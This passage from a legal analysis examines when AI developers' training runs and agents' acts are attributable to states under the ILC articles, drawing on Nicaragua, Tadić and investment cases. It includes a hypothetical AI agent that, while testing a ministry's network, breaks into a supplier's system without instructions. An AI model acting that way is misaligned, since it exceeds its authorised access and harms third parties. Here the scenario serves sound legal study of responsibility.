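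On these terms the accord almost certainly does not bring the companies under Article 5. Article 5 requires empowerment by the law of the state, and a voluntary pledge is a weak basis for that, even if a president signed it. The content of the pledge is a more serious obstacle, because each layer concerns a company's supervision of its own models. OpenAI gains no authority over Meta or the public. It could have hired an auditor without the accord, and it needs no state power to stop its own model from breaking into other systems. The text also describes every company as "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which suggests a private responsibility.

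A state does not delegate its powers to companies merely by leaving their field unregulated. A critic might reply that the government has handed its regulatory role to the industry, since Duball described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation and Trump told reporters that it is "very hard" to have outsiders get into such complex models. If public inspectors would otherwise be doing this work, the companies do seem to be filling in for them. But the accord gives no company a power comparable to that of a medical association authorised by statute to decide who may practise medicine. Such an association exercises public power because its decisions bind doctors who never agreed to them.

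The accountability it creates is also mostly internal, because each company's teams and auditors report to a committee of its own board. The task force helped set the dates, which gives the government some influence over the companies' timetables but does not grant the companies public authority.

A separate review scheme fits Article 5 even less well. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocates of AI legislation and innovation policy, urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems that supports his executive order of 2 June. It also objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The government does the reviewing in such a process, so a company that submits a model is subject to the public power involved, if any.

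Basu noted that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". A statute that only made the four layers compulsory would turn the pledges into duties but leave the developers private. If a statute let the outside auditors block the release of an unsafe model, the auditors would hold a public power. The developer would still be a private company, and its training runs would be no more attributable to the state than before.

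## When does a developer act on a state's instructions or under its effective control?

Article 8 treats a company's conduct as the state's if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, even if the company has no official status or statutory powers.

Article 8 is easier to satisfy than Article 5 in two ways. No law has to empower the company, and its work does not have to be governmental. The International Law Commission was thinking mostly of private people whom officials recruit as auxiliaries but keep outside the official structure, such as "volunteers" sent to a neighbouring country. If a ministry tells a company to train a frontier model, the training can therefore be an act of the state even if it is not a governmental function and other companies do the same work for profit. The difficulty is proving a real link between the state and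 the particular conduct.

### Instructions, direction and control

Instructions, direction and control are alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) gives each term a separate meaning, although lawyers often read them as a single standard. An instruction is an order, command or request for certain conduct, and it need not be very detailed. Direction is a continuing relationship in which the state leads and guides the private party without spelling out every step. Control means that the state has power over the operation from start to finish, including the power to frustrate it.

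In Chen and colleagues' example of control, a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a program that other countries use widely, oversees the production, and makes sure that the program reaches its intended targets. They add that funding, tools, encouragement and general support are not enough for attribution under Article 8.

Whether a claimant relies on instructions, direction or control, the link must be to the conduct in question. For direction or control, the Commission required that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the conduct was an integral part of it. Proof that officials closely supervised a company's work on one model would therefore do little to show that the state controlled its work on other models.

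### The contras and the CIA's own operatives

The International Court of Justice set out the effective control test in Nicaragua's case against the United States. After finding that the contras were not completely dependent on the United States, the Court still had to decide whether particular acts were attributable to it, and reached different results for two groups.

One group was made up of Latin American operatives whom the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid and instructed directly. In early 1984, people paid by the agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports, on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents. Operatives also attacked oil installations, including storage tanks at Corinto. The United States supplied speedboats, guns and ammunition, and its nationals helped plan and direct the attacks. The Court attributed these attacks to the United States, although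 nobody had proved that American military personnel took part directly.

The other group was the contras themselves, whom Nicaragua accused of killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians. The Court found that the United States largely financed, trained and equipped the main contra force, and accepted that American advisers had planned a number of the contras' operations or had at least collaborated closely in planning them. Yet it held that even a decisive part in the financing, training, choice of targets and planning would not be enough by itself to attribute the abuses to the United States, because the contras could well have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses occurred.

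Nicaragua argued that the timing of American funding showed control, since every contra offensive followed new funding. The Court replied that an offensive might well have to wait for funds, but that this did not show that the United States had provided them to start that particular offensive. A claimant would face the same problem with a government grant for computing power, because showing that the grant may have made a training run possible does not prove that officials ordered the run.

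The Court held the United States responsible for its own agencies' help to the contras. The CIA had given the contras a manual on psychological warfare that advised "neutralizing" local judges and officials. The Court found that the United States had encouraged unlawful acts by producing and distributing the manual, but it did not attribute any resulting acts to the United States. Similarly, if a ministry gave a developer a guide to making models better at hacking, giving the guide would be an act of the state, but the developer's use of it would not be attributable to the state without a further link between them.

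### Each operation at Srebrenica

In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice applied the test to the massacres at Srebrenica. Bosnia had to show that Belgrade had given instructions or exercised effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred", though it did not have to show at this stage that the killers depended completely on Belgrade.

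Bosnia argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the Court should look for control over the whole body of operations. The Court rejected this argument and held that the rules of attribution do not vary with the nature of the wrongful act unless states have clearly expressed a special rule.

A claimant might make a similar argument about AI, because training a large model can take months and involve thousands of small decisions. The Court would presumably give the same answer, but it did not explain how finely to divide an operation. A single training run seems a sensible unit because it has a beginning, an end and a definite product, while a company's entire research programme seems much too broad.

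The Srebrenica evidence shows that a state's instructions or control must extend to the specific wrongful acts. A Dutch report recorded that two intelligence services believed the military operations of July 1995 were coordinated with Belgrade, but it found no evidence that Yugoslav personnel had helped to prepare the executions. Even proof that Belgrade had coordinated the attack on the town would not have established its control of the massacres that followed. Bosnia also relied on testimony about President Slobodan Milošević's dealings with the Bosnian Serb leaders, but the Court considered this evidence of influence rather than control. It concluded that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Belgrade's instructions or effective control.

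The Court also explained that, if it had found instructions or control, Yugoslavia would have been responsible because its own organs had given the instructions or exercised the control. The killers would not have become organs of the state. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains one model on a ministry's orders is still a private company. This limits how much of the company's business a treaty exemption based on Article 8 could cover, unless the drafters chose the looser test of overall control, which the Court rejected.

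### Conduct that departs from the instructions

Article 7 attributes the conduct of organs and companies with public powers to the state even when they disobey it. It does not cover people whose conduct can be attributed to the state only under Article 8. For them, the Commission proposed asking whether the unauthorised conduct "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it". A state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, their conduct is attributable to it even if they ignored particular instructions.

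The word "incidental" can mislead here, because the Commission also excluded conduct that was "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation and had escaped the state's control. The two passages are consistent if the question is whether the conduct was part of doing the job. Suppose a ministry hires a driver to take documents abroad. Forcing his way through a border barrier to deliver them on time is part of the job, but robbing a shop on the way is not.

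Chen and colleagues take the stricter view that conduct beyond a state's instructions is not attributable to the state. They would probably treat the broken barrier as the driver's own act, unless the ministry had told him to get through at any cost.

### An AI agent that oversteps its task

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps. Suppose a ministry hires a contractor to test the security of its own network, and the contractor gives the task to an agent. The agent finds a password belonging to one of the ministry's foreign suppliers and, though nobody told it to, breaks into the supplier's system.

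Before applying Article 8, a lawyer must identify whose conduct is at issue. The article refers to persons and groups, and the Commission required some human conduct, individual or collective, behind every act of a state. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for agents that would refuse to break designated treaties, interprets this requirement loosely and suggests that an agent's conduct might be attributable to the state that deployed it as long as people had some part in configuring, prompting or deploying it. On this reading, the agent would be acting on the state's instructions under Article 8 because officials had prompted it.

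Other scholarship on military AI starts from the human decision to develop or deploy the system. As a machine does more by itself, its operator's conduct explains less of the result, and the decisions of those who chose to use it become more important. When an air defence system fires automatically, for instance, the operator has very little time to intervene, so the relevant conduct is the decision to activate the system and the choice of limits within which it may fire. If state organs made these decisions, their conduct is attributable to the state.

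The second approach fits current law better because it does not require treating software as a person. It also answers much of the worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI agent causes harm and no state is responsible because no person committed the act. But even after finding a human decision behind the harm, a claimant must still connect that decision to the state if a private contractor made it.

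In the example, the contractor's staff chose the agent, gave it access to the network and started it, all to carry out the ministry's instructions. The break-in itself is harder to classify. Hackers often enter a network through a supplier, so the agent may have been doing the job it was given. But the ministry asked for a test of its own network, and a lawful request does not normally make it responsible for an unlawful way of carrying it out. The answer could depend on how the task was worded. An instruction to find any way in comes close to inviting the break-in, while a list of permitted systems would count against attribution. If the agent had used the supplier's computers to mine cryptocurrency, it would clearly have gone beyond the mission.

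If officials watched the agent's work as it happened, approved each stage and could stop it, the break-in would probably be attributable to the state under the effective control test, even if it violated the written limits.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state has effective control of the agents it deploys because it can switch them off and they cannot run without its computing power. It draws on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which lists the ability to order an activity to stop as one sign of effective control. The argument adds little when a ministry runs the agent itself, because Articles 4 and 7 already cover what its officials do with the agent.

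The argument for state control is weaker when a contractor runs the agent. In the Nicaragua case, the United States' power to cut off aid gave it only a potential for control. A stop button is more precise because it can end one operation without ending the whole relationship. Even so, it is hard to argue that the ministry controlled the break-in if no official was watching the agent or had any say in what it did next.

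These rules give a ministry a somewhat perverse incentive to hire a contractor and pay little attention to its work. If the ministry's own staff run the agent, the state bears the risk that they will exceed their orders. If the ministry hires a contractor and supervises it closely, the state may bear much the same risk. Attribution is least likely when the ministry pays the contractor little attention, although the state might then breach a duty of due diligence.

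### A ministry's model on a shared cluster

Consider an invented contract between a defence ministry and an AI company. The company is to train a model for intelligence analysis on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that the company owns. The training run will last about three months, on these terms:

- The ministry selects all the training data, and the company may not add any.
- The ministry writes the tests that the model must take every two weeks, and decides after each test whether the run continues.
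- Two officials work at the data centre and can halt the run at any time.
- The company may train its next commercial model on the rest of the cluster, and the ministry has no say in that work.

The training run for the ministry is very likely attributable to the state. The ministry ordered it, which is an instruction. There is also a good case that the ministry has effective control, because it chooses the data, sets the tests and decides every two weeks whether to continue. That repeated decision matters most because it means officials regularly use their power over the run. The arrangement resembles Chen and colleagues' example of a software company, but without the secrecy and malicious purpose.

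This would not turn almost every government supplier into an agent of the state. An order for a finished product, such as boots for an army, is mainly an instruction to deliver it. Even if the army sets a specification and tests the result, it usually leaves the manufacturer to decide how to make the product. If the ministry had bought access to an existing model, its order could not have been an instruction to train it, because the training was already over. Attribution also has no consequences for the state unless the conduct breaches an obligation, which making boots rarely does.

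The commercial run is private because the ministry gave no instructions about it and does not control it, even though it uses the same computers. It would probably still be private if the ministry had paid for the cluster, since American money and weapons did not make the contras' abuses attributable to the United States.

Applying the rules to other acts under the contract gives the following results, all of which are inferences:

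| Act | Attributable to the state? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry orders the model | Yes | The ministry is an organ |
| Before the contract, the company trained an earlier model that it now uses as a starting point | No | There were no instructions or control at the time |
| Engineers choose technical settings that the contract leaves open | Very likely | The choices are part of the run that the ministry ordered and controls |
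| Engineers add stolen medical records to the training data, against the contract | Probably | The ministry controls the run, even though the engineers ignored an instruction |
| An engineer copies the ministry's model into a commercial product | Probably not | The copying is outside the mission and the officials' control |
| The company trains its commercial model | No | The ministry neither ordered nor controls this run |

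The stolen records are the most debatable case. The ministry would argue that it cannot control what engineers hide from it. A claimant would reply that officials were testing the run that used the records and could stop it, and that the Commission's rule is meant to cover operations in which someone ignores an instruction. The claimant has the better argument if the officials could have found the records by checking the data. If the engineers had falsified the logs, the ministry's control over that part of the run would look much less effective.

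Suppose the ministry also orders the company to stop the commercial run for a week so that the ministry's model can use the whole cluster. The order is an act of the state, and the pause is probably attributable to the state too, because the company paused on the state's instructions. The commercial training before and after the pause is still the company's own conduct.

A treaty inspector would struggle to tell the two runs apart, because they would share a building, staff and an electricity supply. The inspector would need records showing which computers worked on which model, who approved the data and who could stop each run.

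### The National Security Agency's request

A reported request to two American developers raises the question of whether a company that stops work can be acting for the state. The research at issue began as the companies' own. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how its researchers had used a Claude model to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected systems in use.

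*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration then asked the laboratories to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a more specific account from the New York Times, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt the research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The NSA has since disputed the reports that it asked for a pause, as *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December.

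If the NSA made the request, the request was an act of the United States, because the agency is a state organ. Chen and colleagues use it as an example of an organ that domestic law recognises. The request would be an act of the state however the companies responded, and whether or not the agency had the legal authority to ask. This does not imply that the request broke international law.

If a company carried on with the research, its work remained private because it was acting against the NSA's request. If it paused, the pause might be attributable to the United States, since an omission can be an act of the state and Chen and colleagues count a request as an instruction. A claimant would have to show that the company paused because of the request. Anthropic or OpenAI might have had other reasons, such as a fear that someone would steal the results. A company that had already decided to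 stop would not be acting on the NSA's instructions merely because the agency later asked it to.

A mere request arguably should not count as an instruction. Governments constantly ask companies to do things, and a company that agrees may just have been persuaded. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", and a business that follows its regulator's wishes is not usually thought to be acting for the state. But Article 8 does not require compulsion, and the Commission's "volunteers" could presumably have refused to go. The case for attribution gets stronger as the request becomes more specific and the evidence that the company acted because of it becomes clearer.

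In a dispute over the pause, attribution might matter little, because a state that objected could complain directly about the NSA's request without attributing the companies' inaction to the United States. Attribution would matter more for the small teams that the agency reportedly wanted. The evidence about Belgrade and Srebrenica suggests that coordination alone would not make their research American state conduct. If the NSA chose which ciphers a team attacked, approved its experiments and could stop them, that research would probably be under the agency's effective control. The company's other research would still be private, and so would the training of the model that the team used, unless the agency had also ordered or controlled that training.

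## Would the looser test of overall control give a different answer?

Under the effective control test, a training run usually counts as private if the government neither ordered nor supervised it, even if the government paid for the laboratory and helped set its goals. The overall control test could reverse that result, because under it everything an organised group does counts as the state's conduct if the state supports the group and helps plan or coordinate its general activity.

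The test comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court that tried individuals for crimes in the Yugoslav wars. Its appeals chamber set out the test in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić. The International Court of Justice rejected it as a test of state responsibility in 2007.

### Why a criminal court ruled on attribution

The charges against Tadić included grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, a class of war crimes that exists only in international conflicts. The trial judges cleared him of those charges because they considered the conflict internal. The prosecution appealed, and the appeals chamber had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting their own government on behalf of Yugoslavia.

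The ICTY (1999) started from the Third Geneva Convention, which covers militias "belonging" to a party to a conflict. The judges took this to imply some control by that party, but found nothing in the law of war about how much, so they turned to the general rules on state responsibility. The prosecution had warned that using those rules would lead to absurd results. The judges replied that both areas of law raise the same preliminary question of when a private person acts for a state, and that the answer must logically be the same in both.

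### Lone individuals and organised groups

The chamber declined to adopt the effective control test for two reasons. First, it considered the test too rigid. The law attributes private conduct to states so that they cannot act through private people and then disown them, and the chamber saw no reason why this should always require a high degree of control. Second, it said courts had not applied such a strict test to armed groups.

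The chamber therefore made the required degree of control depend on who was acting. If a state hires one person to kidnap an official or blow up a power station abroad, a claimant must show that the state gave specific instructions for that act or publicly approved it afterwards. The same applies to an unorganised group, such as the students who stormed the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.

An organised group has a structure, a chain of command and a set of rules, and its members normally do what its leaders say. The chamber concluded that a state in control of the whole group can therefore be responsible for the group's acts without giving instructions for each one. But besides paying for and equipping the group, the state must take part by "coordinating or helping in the general planning of its military activity". When some states gave bases, money and weapons to liberation movements such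 as the African National Congress, other states did not hold them responsible for what the movements did.

Once a state has overall control of a group, even acts by the group that go against the state's instructions are attributable to the state. In this respect the chamber treated the group much like an organ of the state.

The Bosnian Serb army met the test easily. Yugoslavia was still paying that army's officers and supervising its operations, and the chamber found that the two forces were not separate armies "in any genuine sense". These facts went well beyond joint planning, so the case is a poor guide to how small a planning role would satisfy the test.

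The chamber also went further than the International Law Commission in attributing to a state the acts of private people it hires for lawful work. In its example, officials ask a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective mistreats the diplomat instead. The chamber thought the state would be responsible because it had entrusted him with the task. On that reasoning, the AI agent's break-in at a ministry's supplier would probably be attributable to the state, whereas the Commission's approach leaves this in doubt.

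### The International Court of Justice's reply

Bosnia relied on *Tadić* in the Bosnian Genocide case, but the International Court of Justice declined to follow it. The Court gave great weight to the tribunal's findings about the crimes in Bosnia, but not to its views on general international law. The tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals, and in the Court's view it had not needed to rule on state responsibility.

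The Court also separated two questions that the tribunal had joined: whether a conflict is international, and whether a state is responsible for a specific act committed in it. It accepted that overall control may well be a suitable test for the first question, though it took no position on the point. It saw no logical need to use the same test for the second, since a state can be involved enough in a foreign war to make the war international without being responsible for a specific act. A treaty exemption might call for a third test.

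The Court objected mainly on principle. A state is responsible only for its own conduct, but under the overall control test it would also answer for acts that no official had ordered or supervised. The Court thought this stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

The International Law Commission had drawn a similar distinction in 2001, noting that *Tadić* concerned individual criminal responsibility. But it left the question partly open, adding that the necessary degree of control was "a matter for appreciation in each case".

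### Do the precedents support overall control?

Cassese (2007), one of the judges who decided *Tadić*, defended the decision in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He argued that the case for effective control was circular. The Court had announced the test in 1986 without citing any state practice, the Commission had adopted it on the Court's authority, and the Court had then relied on the Commission's article as evidence of custom. Cassese also denied that the tribunal had exceeded its powers, since international courts often have to apply rules from other areas of law to decide cases in their own.

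He also argued that a state that supports a hierarchical group and helps plan its actions normally has a say in whatever the group does. In practice, proof of orders for each act would often be impossible to find, especially when the group is a secretive terrorist organisation.

The charge of circularity is fair, but overall control still needs its own precedents. In 2006 the legal scholar Marko Milanović argued that the cases cited in *Tadić* did not support the test, and Cassese replied to him on two of them.

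The first was *Yeager*, in which the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal attributed to Iran the acts of revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their house in February 1979. Cassese stressed that the tribunal had not required specific instructions from the state. Milanović read the case as one about private actors exercising governmental authority, a basis for attribution that does not require state control. The award largely supports Milanović's reading, because the tribunal reasoned that Iran could not tolerate the guards' exercise of governmental authority and also deny responsibility for their wrongful acts.

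The second was *Loizidou*, in which the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for keeping an owner from her property in northern Cyprus. Milanović argued that the case concerned jurisdiction, meaning whether Turkey owed her human rights duties at all. Cassese answered that the court also had to decide which state was responsible for the violation. But he conceded that the court had referred to Turkey's control over the area, and had only inferred from this that Turkey controlled the local authorities.

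Milanović has the stronger argument on both cases. Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, also rejects overall control and proposes holding a state responsible for complicity when it helps an armed group break the law. The state would then answer for its own part in the wrong, without the group being treated as its agent.

*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, written by a judge of the International Court of Justice, supports a narrower version of overall control. He argued that effective control is too high a threshold when a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes, because the state can carry out a criminal policy through others. The contras, by contrast, could have pursued their aim of overthrowing Nicaragua's government without committing war crimes, so he thought it made sense to ask whether the United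 States had controlled the crimes themselves. This version would rarely apply to AI research, because a ministry and the laboratory it funds usually share a lawful aim, and even a training run that broke a treaty would not normally be an international crime.

### The European Court of Human Rights in 2025

Cassese cited several later judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in support of *Tadić*, so that court is a natural place to look for a change in the law. It had an opportunity to make one in the cases that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia over the war in Ukraine. In January 2023 it found that Russia had jurisdiction over the separatist-held areas of eastern Ukraine from 11 May 2014 (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), its Grand Chamber extended the period to 16 September 2022 and also found jurisdiction over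 complaints about separatist and Russian military attacks.

The American Society of International Law (ASIL) summarised the judgment as finding that Russia had "effective control" over the two self-proclaimed republics in eastern Ukraine. Here the phrase means control of territory, whereas the International Court of Justice uses it to mean control of an operation. *Redefining Jurisdiction and State Responsibility in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, a student article from HULR, says the Grand Chamber held that the acts of local administrations in such territory are "automatically attributable" to the state with jurisdiction. The article describes this as broadening attribution.

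Attributing conduct to a state because it controls the territory is generous to claimants, but it differs from the test in *Tadić*, which required the state to control the group. It would also be unworkable for companies. A state normally controls all of its own territory, so every company in the country would be acting for the state.

The 2025 judgment therefore gives little reason to expect a different result for AI developers. Effective control is still the safer test to treat as the general rule, and a claimant relying on overall control before the International Court of Justice would have to persuade the court to change its position.

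### Is a company an organised group?

Parts of *Tadić* support each answer. In one passage the ICTY applied overall control to armed forces and "any other hierarchically organised group", which seems to include a company. But in its fullest statement of the test, it required specific instructions or later public approval to attribute to a state the acts of a group "that is not militarily organised".

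An AI company has a hierarchy. Its board appoints a chief executive, managers assign work, and employees who ignore them can lose their jobs. Its logo might also count among the "outward symbols of authority" that the chamber associated with organised groups. The chamber's main reason for the looser test was that control over a group's leaders extends to its members, which is also true of many companies.

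But the chamber drew its rule from cases about armed groups, so *Tadić* as written probably does not cover a company, and a tribunal would have to extend it by analogy. The practical case for a looser test is also weaker for companies. A claimant has a better chance of proving who ordered a training run than who ordered a massacre, provided the claimant can obtain the laboratory's contracts, board minutes and computer logs.

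### What would replace military planning?

A tribunal willing to extend the test would still have to decide what counts as helping to plan a laboratory's general activity. No source settles this, but three kinds of official involvement might plausibly count.

Setting research goals is the closest match to overall control, because the goals shape the laboratory's work as a whole, but officials would need a real part in choosing them. A ministry that publishes its priorities and invites grant applications is deciding what to fund, and the laboratories still make their own plans.

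**Approving training runs** could be stronger evidence, depending on the reason for the approval. If officials choose between proposed runs according to the state's goals, they are planning the research, and may even have effective control of the runs they approve. A regulator that only checks whether each run is safe is limiting research that the developer has planned.

**Sitting in on release decisions** is weak evidence of overall control by itself. An official who attends without a vote learns what the company intends to do but does not decide it. A vote would count for more, though the official would cast it only after the laboratory had chosen and finished the research.

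The state must also support the group materially, as it did in *Tadić*. The US Department of Defense paid Anthropic, but no evidence suggests that the department helped plan the company's research. Anthropic's work would therefore probably not be attributable to the United States under the overall control test either.

A laboratory could keep considerable independence and still be under overall control. In a later case that Al-Khasawneh cited, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that armed forces could meet the test while making "autonomous choices of means and tactics", if they shared a common strategy with the state. Cassese gave the example of the South Lebanon Army, a militia that ran the Al-Khiam prison. In 2000 a UN working group on arbitrary detention found that the militia was acting on Israel's behalf, because Israel financed its weapons, trained some of its soldiers and coordinated activity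 with it. It found this even though, according to Israel's evidence, the militia used its own judgement on military matters. That much independence would probably have defeated a claim of complete dependence.

### A national AI programme

Suppose a science ministry funds a private laboratory on these invented terms:

- The ministry pays 70% of the laboratory's budget and gives it time on a national computing cluster.
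- Four officials and four of the laboratory's scientists agree on a research plan every year. This year's plan gives priority to designing new medicines and to reducing the energy that AI uses.
- The laboratory chooses its own staff, data and methods, and decides when to start or stop a training run. The ministry receives a report every three months.
- The laboratory also sells a chatbot, which the plan does not mention.

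In May the laboratory trains a drug-design model larger than an AI treaty allows. The officials learn its size from the next report.

The effective control test is not met because no official directed or supervised the run. The ministry could have threatened to withhold next year's money, but that is only potential control. The plan set a goal and left the laboratory to decide whether to pursue it with one large model, several small ones or some other method. This weakens any argument by a claimant that the plan was itself an instruction, even though instructions need not be very detailed. If the plan had specified a model of that size, it would probably have been an instruction to train one.

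Overall control arguably succeeds. The money and computing time are material support, and the officials help to plan the laboratory's general activity. The laboratory's freedom to choose its methods does not defeat the argument. The claimant's main difficulty is persuading the tribunal that a company can be an organised group at all. If it can, the two tests would give these results:

| Act of the laboratory | Effective control | Overall control |
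|---|---|---|
| Trains the oversized medicine model | Not attributable | Arguably attributable |
| Carries out a run that the officials opposed | Not attributable | Arguably attributable |
| Sells the chatbot | Not attributable | Uncertain |
| Trains a separate model that the ministry ordered and supervised | Attributable | Attributable |

Under the overall control test, the run that the officials opposed is attributable to the state because the *Tadić* chamber did not require a group to have followed the state's instructions. But if the laboratory regularly defied the ministry, that would suggest the ministry did not control it.

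The chatbot is harder to classify. The chamber held that a state with overall control is responsible for the group's activities whether or not it requested each one, which suggests that chatbot sales are attributable too. The ministry could reply that it helped plan research but had no part in the laboratory's commercial business. *Tadić* does not address a group that has a separate line of business.

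The result also depends on what the officials do at the annual meeting. If they sign whatever the scientists have drafted, the ministry is only a funder, and funding alone was not enough in *Tadić*. If they regularly change the plan and the laboratory follows the changes, the argument for overall control is much stronger.

A claimant would probably need still more evidence if the ministry funded a laboratory in another country. The chamber required "more extensive and compelling evidence" when an armed group operated outside the territory of the state that supposedly controlled it.

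## How much do state ownership, funding and contracts count?

Governments own shares in AI companies, subsidise them and buy from them. If a treaty exempted AI that belongs to a state, companies with such ties would soon ask whether the exemption covered them. Under the attribution rules, a shareholding, grant or contract is not enough by itself to make a company's conduct the state's. Each is only evidence, usually of whether the state brought about the particular conduct.

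The International Law Commission discussed state-owned companies in its commentary on Article 8. It began with the principle that international law generally respects the separation between a company and its owners under national law. A company has its own property and debts, and its board makes its decisions, so its acts are not its shareholder's acts, even if one shareholder owns every share. The Commission made an exception where the company is "a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion". It also noted that a state does not become responsible for a company's later conduct merely by setting the company up, even by a special law.

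This is consistent with the Commission's view of organs, under which a state cannot avoid responsibility for a ministry by giving it separate legal personality. A ministry is part of the state whatever its legal form, but a company in which the state merely holds shares is not.

The conduct of a state-owned company is therefore presumed to be private. A claimant can rebut this by showing that the company was exercising public powers (Article 5) or that the state used its ownership or control "specifically in order to achieve a particular result". On this view, a government's 60% stake in an AI laboratory does not by itself make the laboratory's training runs acts of the state. But if the government used its votes to make a reluctant board train a particular model, that training run could be an act of the state.

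### An oil company and a dairy

The Commission took its main examples from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981 after the Iranian revolution.

In *SEDCO, Inc. v. National Iranian Oil Company* (1987), the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that Iran's state-owned oil company had appropriated six drilling rigs and owed the American claimant their full value. The foreign staff of the claimant's subsidiary had left Iran by the end of 1978, leaving the rigs behind. The oil company admitted that it or Iran had taken possession of them around 2 August 1980. It said a government-controlled firm had bought the rigs, but produced no evidence of a purchase.

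The Commission cited *SEDCO* as a case with no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. However, the tribunal left that question open for the rigs. It noted evidence that the taking may have been part of a government policy of nationalising oil drilling, but it did not need to decide the point because it could order the oil company itself to pay. *SEDCO* therefore shows a tribunal treating a company and its owner as separate, but it supports the Commission's rule less strongly than the commentary suggests.

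*Foremost Tehran v. Iran* (1986) concerned Pak Dairy, an Iranian company owned mostly by government bodies and state-owned banks. The American company Foremost held 31% of its shares. In 1979 and 1980 Pak Dairy declared dividends and paid them to its other shareholders but not to Foremost. The tribunal attributed the refusal to pay Foremost to Iran. It awarded $1.4 million in damages but did not find that Iran had expropriated Foremost's interest, according to the D.C. Circuit's *McKesson Corp., et al. v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2012), a later American judgment in the same dispute.

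Holtzmann (1986), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Holtzmann on Expropriation*, agreed with his colleagues about attribution but thought that Iran had expropriated the shares. He wrote that the dairy's chairman, Mohsen Ameli, also chaired a government agency that was a major shareholder. Minutes of a March 1980 board meeting recorded that Ameli and another director from the agency wanted to keep payments to foreigners to a minimum. The board then gave the dispute between Iran and the United States as a reason for not paying foreign shareholders, although it cited no law that suspended such payments.

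The withheld dividends are a good example of what the Commission meant by a particular result. The state's representatives used their seats on the board to keep money from a foreign shareholder, and the minutes recorded a political reason. But Holtzmann gave a broader summary of the award's reasoning, which was that Iran was responsible because directors who represented the state dominated the company's affairs. On that reasoning, nearly every company with a government-controlled board would be acting for the state, but later tribunals have usually required more.

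### When the state controls the board

The closest comparison is *Tulip v. Turkey* (2014), in which a Dutch property developer brought a claim before an ICSID tribunal. The developer belonged to a joint venture that had agreed to build housing for Emlak, a Turkish property company. TOKI, the state housing agency, controlled most of Emlak's voting shares, and TOKI employees held most of the seats on its board. Bayraktar headed both bodies. Emlak ended the contract in May 2010, a day before the deadline, when about a tenth of the work was done.

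The tribunal rejected the presumption, associated with *Maffezini*, that a state-owned company is part of the state. It accepted that TOKI controlled Emlak in the ordinary sense of company law. TOKI may at times have used Emlak to carry out housing policy, and the tribunal would have attributed such conduct to Turkey.

The case therefore depended on why Emlak had ended this contract. The developer pointed to a newspaper article in which Bayraktar, speaking as head of TOKI, said of the termination, "We have to protect the public interest." But Emlak's board minutes recorded legal advice, long delays and a suspected breach of contract. Emlak had earlier given the joint venture 471 extra days, and the project was badly short of money. The majority concluded that the board had made a commercial decision independently of TOKI. One arbitrator disagreed about Article 8 but accepted the result. A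 review panel later rejected the developer's attempt to overturn the award (Law360's *Turkey Keeps Arbitration Award Over Mixed-Use Project*).

The majority in *Tulip* looked for "sovereign direction, instruction or control", as opposed to the control that any majority shareholder exercises in a company's commercial interests. This test is stricter than the Commission's commentary, which refers to a state using its ownership to achieve a particular result and does not require a sovereign purpose. If a government used its shares to make a company train a model purely because it expected the model to be profitable, the training would seem to be an act of the state on the Commission's wording, but would be private under *Tulip*.

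The commentary is the better authority, and under its approach, it does not matter whether conduct that a state has authorised is governmental. But the *Tulip* majority had a practical reason for its limit. Controlling shareholders routinely use their votes to achieve results, so without some limit, little would remain of corporate separateness.

A state can own all of a company without being responsible for its decisions. UNCTAD's *White Industries v. India* summarises a dispute between India and White, an Australian company that had worked on a mine for Coal India. At the time, India owned all of Coal India's shares and controlled appointments to its board. White complained that Coal India had wrongly called on a bank guarantee (a bank's promise to pay if a contractor falls short) and kept the money. The tribunal considered the board appointments and the regular consultation with the government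 on pricing largely irrelevant to Article 8. It did not attribute the call on the guarantee to India, because nothing suggested that Coal India's staff had needed or obtained official approval for it.

White won on a different point, the delay in India's courts. It had spent more than nine years trying to enforce an earlier arbitral award there, and the tribunal awarded it 4.1 million Australian dollars, according to UNCTAD. Courts are state organs, so White did not need Article 8 to attribute the delay to India.

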